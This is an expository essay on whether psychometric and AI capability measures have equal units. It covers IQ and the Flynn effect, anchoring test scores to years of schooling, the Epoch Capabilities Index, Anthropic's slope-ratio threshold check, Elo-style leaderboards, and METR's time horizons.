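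Giangrande and colleagues similarly concluded that the gains did not come entirely from the general factor, g. If they had, each subtest would have risen in proportion to its loading on g, but eight of the 11 did not. Scores on coding and on arranging pictures in order rose faster than their loadings predicted, while vocabulary lagged behind its predicted gain by the equivalent of 3.25 IQ points per decade. These departures depend on a single-factor model that fitted the data rather poorly. Some critics call gains of this kind "hollow" because they do not reflect g, but Giangrande and colleagues reply that g is a statistical construct, not the same thing as intelligence. They compare the gains to the harm that iodine deficiency does to children's minds, which matters even though it doesn't track g exactly.

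Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, used a theory of how people solve reasoning problems to predict where invariance would fail. They tested its predictions on letter series and word series, two kinds of test with large Flynn effects, by comparing people of the same age from different generations. Predicting a violation is more informative than finding one afterwards, because a theory that predicts which questions will change can explain part of the gain. Invariance does hold in some comparisons. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found that it held for a form of reasoning on which scores fell.

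A test can be invariant across generations and still be only ordinal, without equal units, because stretching the trait scale in the same way for both generations preserves invariance. If invariance fails, even a ranking of people from different generations is unreliable.

Both properties can matter in court. In some American murder cases, an IQ below about 70 helps to protect a defendant from execution. Barrett, in *Does it Matter if Psychological Attributes Do Not Vary as Quantities?*, proposes asking an expert witness what the ten points between 65 and 75 consist of, and expects the witness to have no evidence. Comparing a score with a cutoff needs only order, so his challenge does not make the cutoff itself meaningless. It is a more serious problem for adjustments for the Flynn effect. If a court subtracts 0.3 points for each year since the test's norms were collected, a score of 75 on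 a test with 20-year-old norms becomes 69. The defendant's life may then depend on the assumption that people near 70 gained as much as people near 100.

### What survives rescaling

Changing the scale affects correlations much less than growth rates. If IQs follow a normal curve, the correlation between IQ and its square is .994. If IQ also has a straight-line relation with later earnings and a correlation of .50, squaring the scores would reduce that correlation to .497, a difference no researcher would notice in a real sample. Stretching the scale until the step from 130 to 145 was 20 times as large as the step from 85 to 100 would reduce the correlation to .38. Few psychologists would consider such a scale, and rank correlations would not change even then.

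Many researchers regard the dispute about scales as of little practical importance because mild rescaling barely changes correlations, which depend mostly on the broad pattern from the lowest scores to the highest. Growth rates can change more, because they depend on the size of steps in one part of the scale.

Selection by rank is even safer, since it depends only on the order of scores. Forecasts for individuals also stay the same when the scale changes, if the forecaster fits a suitable curve. Relabeling a test score of 12 as 144 doesn't change which people got that score, so their average earnings or years of schooling are unchanged.

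### Tying scores to later life

Bond and Lang use this last fact to make a scale with meaningful units. They replace each test score with the average number of years of schooling that pupils with that score in that grade eventually completed. If pupils who score 11 go on to complete an average of 10.6 years and pupils who score 12 complete 10.8, the step between the two scores is 0.2 years. Changing the original scores in any way that preserves their order does not affect the result.

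Errors in the test cause a complication. Some pupils with high scores were lucky, so their average schooling is closer to the overall average than their true achievement would suggest. In a simple case with normally distributed achievement and errors, the gap between two groups shrinks by the factor

β = σ²_A / (σ²_A + σ²_ν)

where σ²_A is the variance of achievement and σ²_ν is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true gap is always 0.9 years, and β is 0.5 for a noisy kindergarten test and 0.9 for a better test in third grade. The gap will appear to grow from 0.45 years to 0.81, although nothing has changed. Bond and Lang estimated the shrinkage by using pupils' scores from the year before, and then corrected for it.

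Without the correction, the gap between Black and white pupils grew rapidly in the early school years, as Fryer and Levitt had found. With the correction, the gap stayed roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of schooling in reading and nearly a full year in mathematics. A few measures of the children's early environment explained much of the gap, and in some cases all of it, though Bond and Lang urge caution about such results. Measured in earnings, the gaps were about 10 to 12%.

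What happens after kindergarten can still matter when the gap on this scale is constant. The scale measures expected schooling, which already reflects what usually happens to children with a given score. If poor kindergarten results tend to lead to poor schools, the kindergarten gap includes the effect of those schools.

The units also depend on the outcome. Meredith Phillips, whom Ballou quotes, called this kind of solution very unsatisfactory because the relation between scores and outcomes probably has a different shape for each outcome. Equal steps in expected schooling may be unequal steps in expected earnings. Ballou adds that every new test would need its own data on later life, which could take years to collect. He also doubts that schools should judge pupils' gains by their value to society, since education is meant to give people skills they can use as they choose. Anchoring gives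 researchers an interval scale of something worth knowing, such as expected years of schooling, but it doesn't show how far apart two people are in intelligence.

The table lists the scale that common claims need. Claims that compare groups or generations also need measurement invariance.

| Claim | Example | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | One applicant scored higher than another | Ordinal |
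| Prediction | Higher scorers tend to earn more | Ordinal |
| Mean gap, direction | One group is ahead on average | Ordinal if that group has at least as large a share above every score; otherwise interval |
| Mean gap, size | Two groups are as far apart as two others | Interval |
| Growth rate | Pupils learn less each year as they get older | Interval, covering all the ages |
| Interaction | Tutoring helps weak pupils more than strong ones | Interval, unless the groups change places or move in opposite directions |

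## Do composite AI capability indices have equal units?

AI researchers face the problem that school testers solve with vertical scaling, because each benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) covers only part of the range of ability. Weak models fail nearly all of a hard benchmark, and strong ones soon solve nearly all of an easy one, sometimes within months of its release. To track progress for longer, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model one number. People then treat how fast that number rises as the speed of AI progress, which makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of capability at every level.

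Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models the index rates, funded the paper that describes the method.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which is the two-parameter model of item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

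score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is the benchmark's discrimination. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's index score | Predicted score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Predicted score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
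|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A computer program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 50% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. The harder benchmark is then one unit more difficult. Model Y, tested only on the easier benchmark, scores 73%, so it is one unit above that benchmark. Model Z, tested only on the harder benchmark, also scores 73%, so it is two units above the easier benchmark and one unit above Y, although Y and Z have no benchmark in common.

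The formula does not fix the zero or the unit, so Epoch sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025. The original paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used a different scale, on which GPT-5 scored about 2.65. Converting between the two scales is like converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

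Fixing the scores of two models does not make the steps between them equal, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers can agree at two fixed points and disagree in between. Epoch AI nevertheless calls the scale linear in its FAQ and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. The claims about impressiveness and slopes both require an interval scale.

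### How the curve sets the spacing

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve places scores of 27%, 50% and 88% at −1, 0 and 2 units from the benchmark's difficulty. A rise from 50% to 88% therefore counts twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50%. If capability instead increased in a straight line with the score, it would count about 1.65 times as much. The table sets the rise from 27% to 50% equal to 1 on both scales.

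| Rise in score | Size on the logistic curve | Size on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Because of Lord's stretch, a good fit alone cannot settle the spacing, but the data can still favour one curve if the same curve has to work for every benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line explained 86.8%, but another measure of fit slightly favoured the logistic curve. Both curves missed the actual scores by about 10 percentage points on average, and errors of that size can easily hide the difference between them.

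In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026), a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, uses this result in a wider criticism. He argues that the index gets its intervals from the logistic curve, as IQ does from the normal curve. He admits that evidence can sometimes favour one curve over another. Chess ratings once used the normal curve, but weaker players won more often than it predicted, so the organisers changed to the logistic curve. The two curves differ mainly in how often they predict upsets, so the corresponding evidence for AI would come from benchmark scores near 0% and 100%, which Lewis considers too noisy to decide between them.

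He also thinks the choice of curve has little effect on the overall trend. The index correlates at about .97 with the models' plain rank order, so a graph of ranks over time looks much like a graph of index scores. This supports the overall rise, but it is little evidence of whether progress was faster in one year than the year before. Ballou's rescaled mathematics scores also looked almost like the originals, yet the rescaling greatly changed which pupils seemed to gain most.

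### Tests of the index

Ho and colleagues checked whether their results depended on particular benchmarks. On their original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the fit 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the reference benchmark made little difference. They also compared benchmarks that AI companies advertise in their own publications with those they do not mention. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, and random splits often produced gaps as large.

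These checks show that the trend does not come from a few odd or heavily gamed benchmarks. They do not test for equal units, because each refit used the same logistic curve and would have reproduced any distortion the curve caused.

A comparison of successive OpenAI models comes closer to testing Epoch's claim about impressiveness. When the analysis included older models, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that improvement less noticeable, and that the older models' scores are unreliable because the data are sparse. Lewis argues more simply that the size of the steps comes from the modelling assumptions and was never likely to match people's impressions.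 Impressions are vague evidence, but little other evidence could test a claim that equal steps are equally impressive.

A physicist would look for a law that connects the index with something already measured, such as training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Ho and colleagues estimated how capability rises with the logarithm of training compute within three families of Meta's models, each trained with one recipe. Ten times the compute added about 0.41 units in the LLaMA family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. If the same law held for all three families and the units were equal, these figures should match. Ho and colleagues do not know why the gain is smaller in the newest family. The scale may be compressed at higher levels, extra compute may have helped those models less, or the estimates may be too noisy, since each family has only four models.

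### When benchmarks follow the models

Unlike a unit in the Rasch model, an index point does not multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, because the benchmarks have different slopes. Ten index points multiply the odds (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Different slopes don't rule out equal units, as Ballou pointed out, but they make the size of every gap between scores depend on the slope estimates.

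Suppose a model scores 27% on a new benchmark and its successor scores 73%. The successor is two units more capable if the benchmark's slope is 1, but only one unit more capable if the slope is 2. The slope cannot be determined from the two scores alone, so the program has to infer it from models that also took other benchmarks. A sequence of benchmarks with ever steeper slopes could therefore make slowing progress look steady. Lewis says that these cases can be distinguished mathematically only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. On every benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% must then be about the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. Without that assumption, the index becomes something like Mokken's models, which give only an order.

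The data are also much sparser than in human testing. A question bank for people may contain hundreds of items, each tried by thousands of test-takers. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the index, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Vertical scaling of school tests gave conflicting results about children's growth even with far more data.

The dispute matters most for the apparent speed-up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the leading models, using a program to estimate where the lines met. The estimate was April 2024. Scores rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. On simulated data with steady progress, the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

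They think the likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at around the same time. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Designers want benchmarks that separate the current leading models, so they tend to test what those models are getting better at. The index may therefore have shifted towards the skills that were improving fastest.

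Suppose an index is a simple average of benchmark scores, and models always improve by two units a year in mathematics and by one unit a year in everything else. If a quarter of the benchmarks test mathematics, the index rises by 1.25 units a year. If new benchmarks increase that share to three quarters, the index rises by 1.75 units a year. Progress then seems to have sped up by 40%, although no skill is improving any faster than before.

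Epoch compared the index with three other measures. Progress sped up in 2024 on a set of mathematics benchmarks and on a version of the time horizon, which rates AI systems by how long their tasks take people, but not on WeirdML. Lewis thinks this pattern fits his explanation. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of benchmarks could not affect its trend. Only one benchmark in the mathematics set dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30 to 40% lower than that of the others. The time horizon also combines easier and harder sets of tasks.

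Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive. A real acceleration would produce the same patterns if the program estimated the slopes correctly. Older benchmarks might also seem to discriminate less because most recent models score close to the maximum on them. A reader replied that the agreement between the index and the time horizon partly validates both. Lewis agreed that it supports a general sense in which some models are more capable than others, but said it does not establish how large the differences are. A better test would be to give every leading model since 2023 the same varied set of benchmarks, so that the mix could not change. That set would need questions that are neither too hard for the oldest models nor too easy for the newest.

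Epoch AI has since addressed one of his smaller complaints. The fit in the 2025 paper pulled every estimate slightly towards a default value. The current fit places almost no prior restriction on capability or difficulty and estimates from the data how much the slopes vary, but it still uses the logistic curve.

Combining more benchmarks may not solve the problem either. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that distortions cancel only if they are independent, and that most benchmarks share the same design habits. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may be worth about three independent pieces of evidence.

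### One axis or several

A single index also assumes that capability varies along one dimension. Ho and colleagues call this assumption false but useful. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their index explained 81% of the variation on average, and some of the remaining variation was systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham in which two components explained most of the differences in benchmark scores, and the main one resembled the index. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

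A specialised model's position therefore depends on which benchmarks the index includes, just as a person's rank on a composite IQ depends on the weights of the subtests. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence, even though every model's answers stayed the same.

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen benchmarks for the cybersecurity index. Epoch places these scores on the same scale as its general index, so a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index. But the shared scale doesn't show that five points of mathematics equal five points of coding. *ADELE technical blog* describes a finer division that profiles each model across 18 kinds of task demand. Profiles avoid the question of how to weigh one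 skill against another, but each level in a profile still needs a unit.

### Odds of winning

Ratings based on contests have a clearer unit. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

P = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Zero is a true zero, since a player with no strength always loses. Strength is therefore a ratio scale. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, express the same model on a logarithmic scale:

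P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or champions. Doubling a player's odds of beating any given opponent adds about 120 points to their rating. The Elo formula is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question, so Elo ratings form an interval scale of the log-odds of winning.

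The model's predictions can be wrong. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C should be 6 to 1. In a game like rock, paper, scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of ratings could fit all three results.

Some AI leaderboards use the same method. People compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The rating measures a model's odds of winning a vote, which depend on both how large the differences are and how well voters notice them. Lewis gives the example of two workers, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so her rating will be far above Bob's. An employer who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose between them almost at random, so the same two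 workers will have similar ratings.

Chess shows a similar gap between winning and ability. Lewis notes that the best chess programs never lose to people. Their odds of winning are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. One reader of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggested combining benchmarks by treating each one as a match between every pair of models and calculating Elo ratings from the results. This would give the index a unit with a clear meaning. But if a new model beat an old one by a single percentage point on every benchmark, its odds would again be infinite. Michell's error paradox has the same cause, because a scale built from odds can measure the distance between two competitors only if the weaker one sometimes wins.

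### Weighted averages

Other indices are weighted averages of scores on several benchmarks, such as the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A point on such an index also has a definite meaning, one percentage point of the weighted average on that particular collection of tasks. Whether equal gains on the index are equal gains in capability depends on the weights.

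| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Equal weights | Three quarters on easy | Three quarters on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 60 | 10 | 35 | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| 2025 model | 90 | 15 | 52.5 | 71.3 | 33.8 |
| 2026 model | 95 | 50 | 72.5 | 83.8 | 61.3 |
| Gain from 2024 to 2025 | | | 17.5 | 23.8 | 11.3 |
| Gain from 2025 to 2026 | | | 20 | 12.5 | 27.5 |

Progress is almost steady when the benchmarks have equal weights. It slows by half with more weight on the easy benchmark and more than doubles with more weight on the hard one. The three models rank in the same order every time. A company that replaces an easy benchmark with a harder one makes the same kind of change.

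The questions inside a benchmark raise the same problem. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more of them, but the score does not show whether the model became better at mathematics in general or learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

### Using the slope in safety decisions

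Anthropic uses an index of this kind to help judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably as a result of automating research.

Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index from many internal benchmarks to check for acceleration. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, introduced the slope ratio. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits two joined lines to its index over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. Another page of notes, *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.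 Anthropic said the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method, and attributed the bend to research advances that people had made without much help from AI.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not continue the acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes Anthropic's figures for the model. The trend before Mythos Preview was about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it, and Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it.

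The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives newer scores. Anthropic calculated the ranges by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

| Model | Score on Anthropic's index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |

Anthropic concluded that the jump at Mythos Preview was a one-time shift that raised the whole trend without making it steeper. It found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, and decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. Besides the index, Anthropic considered internal measures of research speed and its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them, which it gave the most weight. But it removed many of the internal measures from its public report, so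 outsiders have to rely more heavily on the index.

One advantage of a slope ratio is that linear rescaling of the index doesn't change it, because the zero and the unit cancel out. Nonlinear rescaling can change it. Suppose the best model scores 130 at the start of one year, 140 a year later and 150 six months after that. Progress has gone from 10 points a year to 20, so the slope ratio is 2. If points near 150 represent 1.8 times as much capability as points near 130, with a smooth change in between, the ratio becomes 2.7. If they represent just over half as much, it becomes 1.5, though all three scales rank the models in the same order.

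The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's distinction between a one-time jump and a steeper trend, since two parallel lines stay parallel only if the scale has equal units. The risk is smaller for the three scores in the table, which cover less than three points, because any smooth bend is almost straight over such a short range. Comparing the recent pace with the pace of several years ago is much riskier, because those scores cover much more of the scale and come from different benchmarks. For this kind of decision, Anthropic could report how much the slope ratio changes under other plausible response functions, as well as other benchmarks.

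### Questions that need only order

Some questions about AI progress can be answered without equal units. For example, a researcher can measure how far one company is behind another by counting the months between the dates when each first reached the same score. Stretching the index would change the score's value but not those dates.

Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods, can also avoid the problem. Ho and colleagues measured this progress as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. Their main estimate, a sixfold fall each year, used the assumed straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of compute, so it depended on the spacing of the index. As a check, they looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This method depends less on the spacing because it requires little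 more than judging which models are about equally capable. The median fall was tenfold a year, but the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and there were too few comparable models for a precise estimate.

### Towards a measurement theory for AI

A more ambitious proposal is to build an index that has passed tests of equal units. One way, which Lewis describes, is to assemble benchmarks with nearly identical discriminations, so that the Rasch model could replace the two-parameter model, and then use measurement theory to show that capability and difficulty combine additively. He notes that selecting benchmarks to fit the model and then citing the fit as evidence would be circular, so the scale would need support from other data.

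AI models are in some ways much better subjects for this work than people, because they do not get tired and a researcher can reset a model and ask it the same question hundreds of times. Each row of a conjoint table can therefore be a single model instead of a group of people with the same total score, and each cell can be that model's success rate on one question. Researchers could then check the cancellation conditions without assuming a logistic curve. They could also disable parts of a model, which would give them some of the control over ability that Trendler said psychologists lack.

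Testing for independence would require results for individual questions. Ho and colleagues used average scores because question-level data are unavailable for many benchmarks, and they recommend collecting these data. If one model did better on algebra than on geometry and another did the reverse, the table of results would violate independence, and no single scale could represent both models' abilities.

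Lewis also hopes for a theory that would do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. He points to scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size, data and compute and its errors in predicting text, as the nearest thing AI has to physical laws. But AI lacks an equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water, which gave thermometer makers reference points that didn't depend on any particular thermometer. Epoch has to calibrate its index with two AI models instead.

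Even if an index satisfied the Rasch model, its equal units would be units of success on benchmark questions. Lewis calls this the right ruler for the wrong thing, because people want to know how good a model is at mathematics or programming, and equal gains on test questions may not be equal gains in those. He thinks economic measures, such as what customers will pay for a better model, have the fewest problems, because what they measure is already in units of money. This is similar to Bond and Lang's use of years of schooling as a scale for test scores, and it has the same limit. A price measures how much buyers value an improvement, which could be a great deal even if the difference in capability were small.

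## Do task length or task difficulty give machine ability a natural unit?

A unit of ability could also come from the tasks. A capability index bases its points on the spread of models' scores across benchmarks, but some features of a task don't depend on any model's score, such as how long people need to finish it or how complicated its solution is. If one of those features has equal units, researchers could use them to express a system's ability as the most demanding task it can manage.

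### Timing tasks in human minutes

Time is the obvious candidate, because minutes form a ratio scale. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known time-based measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon does not show how long a system can work alone. The measure ignores the AI's time, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

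METR's test suite in early 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Paid professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of them against the clock. METR combined their successful times with a geometric mean, which turns times of one hour and four hours into two hours. Each AI system then tried each task several times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to its successes:

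P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The odds of success are (h / t)^β, so this is an item response model with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The table uses a slope of 0.6 for both models, close to what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply.

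| Human time for the task | Opus 4.5 (horizon 293 minutes) | Opus 4.6 (horizon 719 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 40% |

The newer model's horizon is 2.5 times as long, but its odds of success on any given task are only 1.7 times as high.

These horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the suite. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the newest results, published on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom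 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the horizon, compared with the 2025 paper's estimate of seven.

The update also shows that a minute of one kind of work is not equivalent to a minute of another. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work, so each domain needs its own scale.

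### Is twice the horizon twice the ability?

Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer. If these minutes were amounts of ability, one version change would, oddly, be a larger advance than everything AI researchers had achieved from the first computers to November 2025.

On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so there were 6.2 doublings between it and Opus 4.5. The last step is about a fifth as large as the progress of the previous two and a half years, which is closer to most people's impression. But the logarithmic scale is not a ratio scale, because its zero is a horizon of one minute if researchers work in minutes and one second if they work in seconds.

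Critics of the literal reading argue that human completion time grows exponentially with difficulty. A mathematics student may recall a multiplication fact in a second, solve a hard school problem in an hour, and need a month of study to answer an advanced exam question. Few people would call the exam question two and a half million times as difficult as the multiplication. Psychometricians commonly model answer times in the same spirit:

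ln t = d − a

where d is the demand of the task and a is the speed or ability of the person, with some random error. Each extra unit of demand multiplies the time by e, and each extra unit of ability divides it by the same amount. If this is how task length works, a horizon that doubles every few months reflects ability that rises by equal steps.

Part of this argument can be tested. The formula implies that an engineer who takes twice as long as another on a ten-minute task should also take twice as long on a ten-hour task. Researchers could check this, and the cancellation conditions, in a table of completion times with people as rows and tasks as columns. METR (2026) found that contractors' times scatter around the typical time by a similar factor for short and long tasks, which mildly supports this implication.

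But no test of this kind could show that the logarithm is the right measure of ability. If the formula holds, so does t = D / A, where D and A are the exponentials of d and a. In this version, someone with twice the ability needs half the time, and ability has a true zero. Both versions fit the same completion times, just as the additive and multiplicative scales of conjoint measurement fit the same table. An employer who pays by the hour has a reason to prefer the multiplicative version. Even so, METR cautions that its tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, unlike most jobs, and that its times reflect a newcomer to the project. A task's length is defined only for a specified kind of worker, since METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's software.

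In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a model that would give the horizon a more definite meaning. Suppose an AI agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount, and that amount, the agent's half-life, would be its 50% horizon. An agent with twice the horizon would run half the risk per minute, so "twice as good" would have an exact meaning, at least for reliability.

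The model predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 74 minutes and a 50% horizon of 409 minutes, a ratio of only 18%. These estimates come from a more flexible survival curve, which allows the risk to change with task length, and are corrected for errors in the task times. GPT-5's results are also hard to reconcile with a constant risk. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same risk, tasks of similar length would all have had mixed results.

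### How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems with the model

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − βθ

where α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and all systems share the slope β. This is the Rasch model with a different unit. METR's formula in effect makes difficulty a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the results determine the shape of the relation, requiring only that longer tasks not be easier on average, and they allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

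Difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The study's curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did. On this evidence, neither minutes nor doublings of time are equal steps in difficulty across the whole scale.

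Leading models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024. If the finding is right, a doubling of the horizon in those years represents less progress than a doubling since then. But the flat stretch may be a result of the choice of tasks. METR's shortest tasks come mostly from one collection and the longer ones from another, and nobody knows whether a different set of two-minute and thirty-minute tasks would show the same pattern. The difficulty scale also depends on the logistic curve, so Lord's stretch applies to it. Nguyen and Fithian's result is still useful because it required a single conversion from time to difficulty to work for all 26 systems, which the data could have contradicted.

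A shared slope also ensures that extra successes can only raise a system's estimate. METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope to each system, does not. When METR edited Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited record was strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so removing them made it steeper and it reached 50% sooner. A measure that can fall when performance improves is not reliable even as a ranking. METR also found that a shared slope best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks.

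Errors in the human times matter too. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody completed a task under timed conditions, METR used an expert's estimate, and 80% of those are within a factor of four. These expert estimates are most common for the long tasks, where they matter most. When METR (2026) announced the enlarged suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since overestimates are more likely to end up at the top. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though METR calls the size of the correction very uncertain.

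ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these uncertainties through to the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as recorded, every horizon grows by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same.

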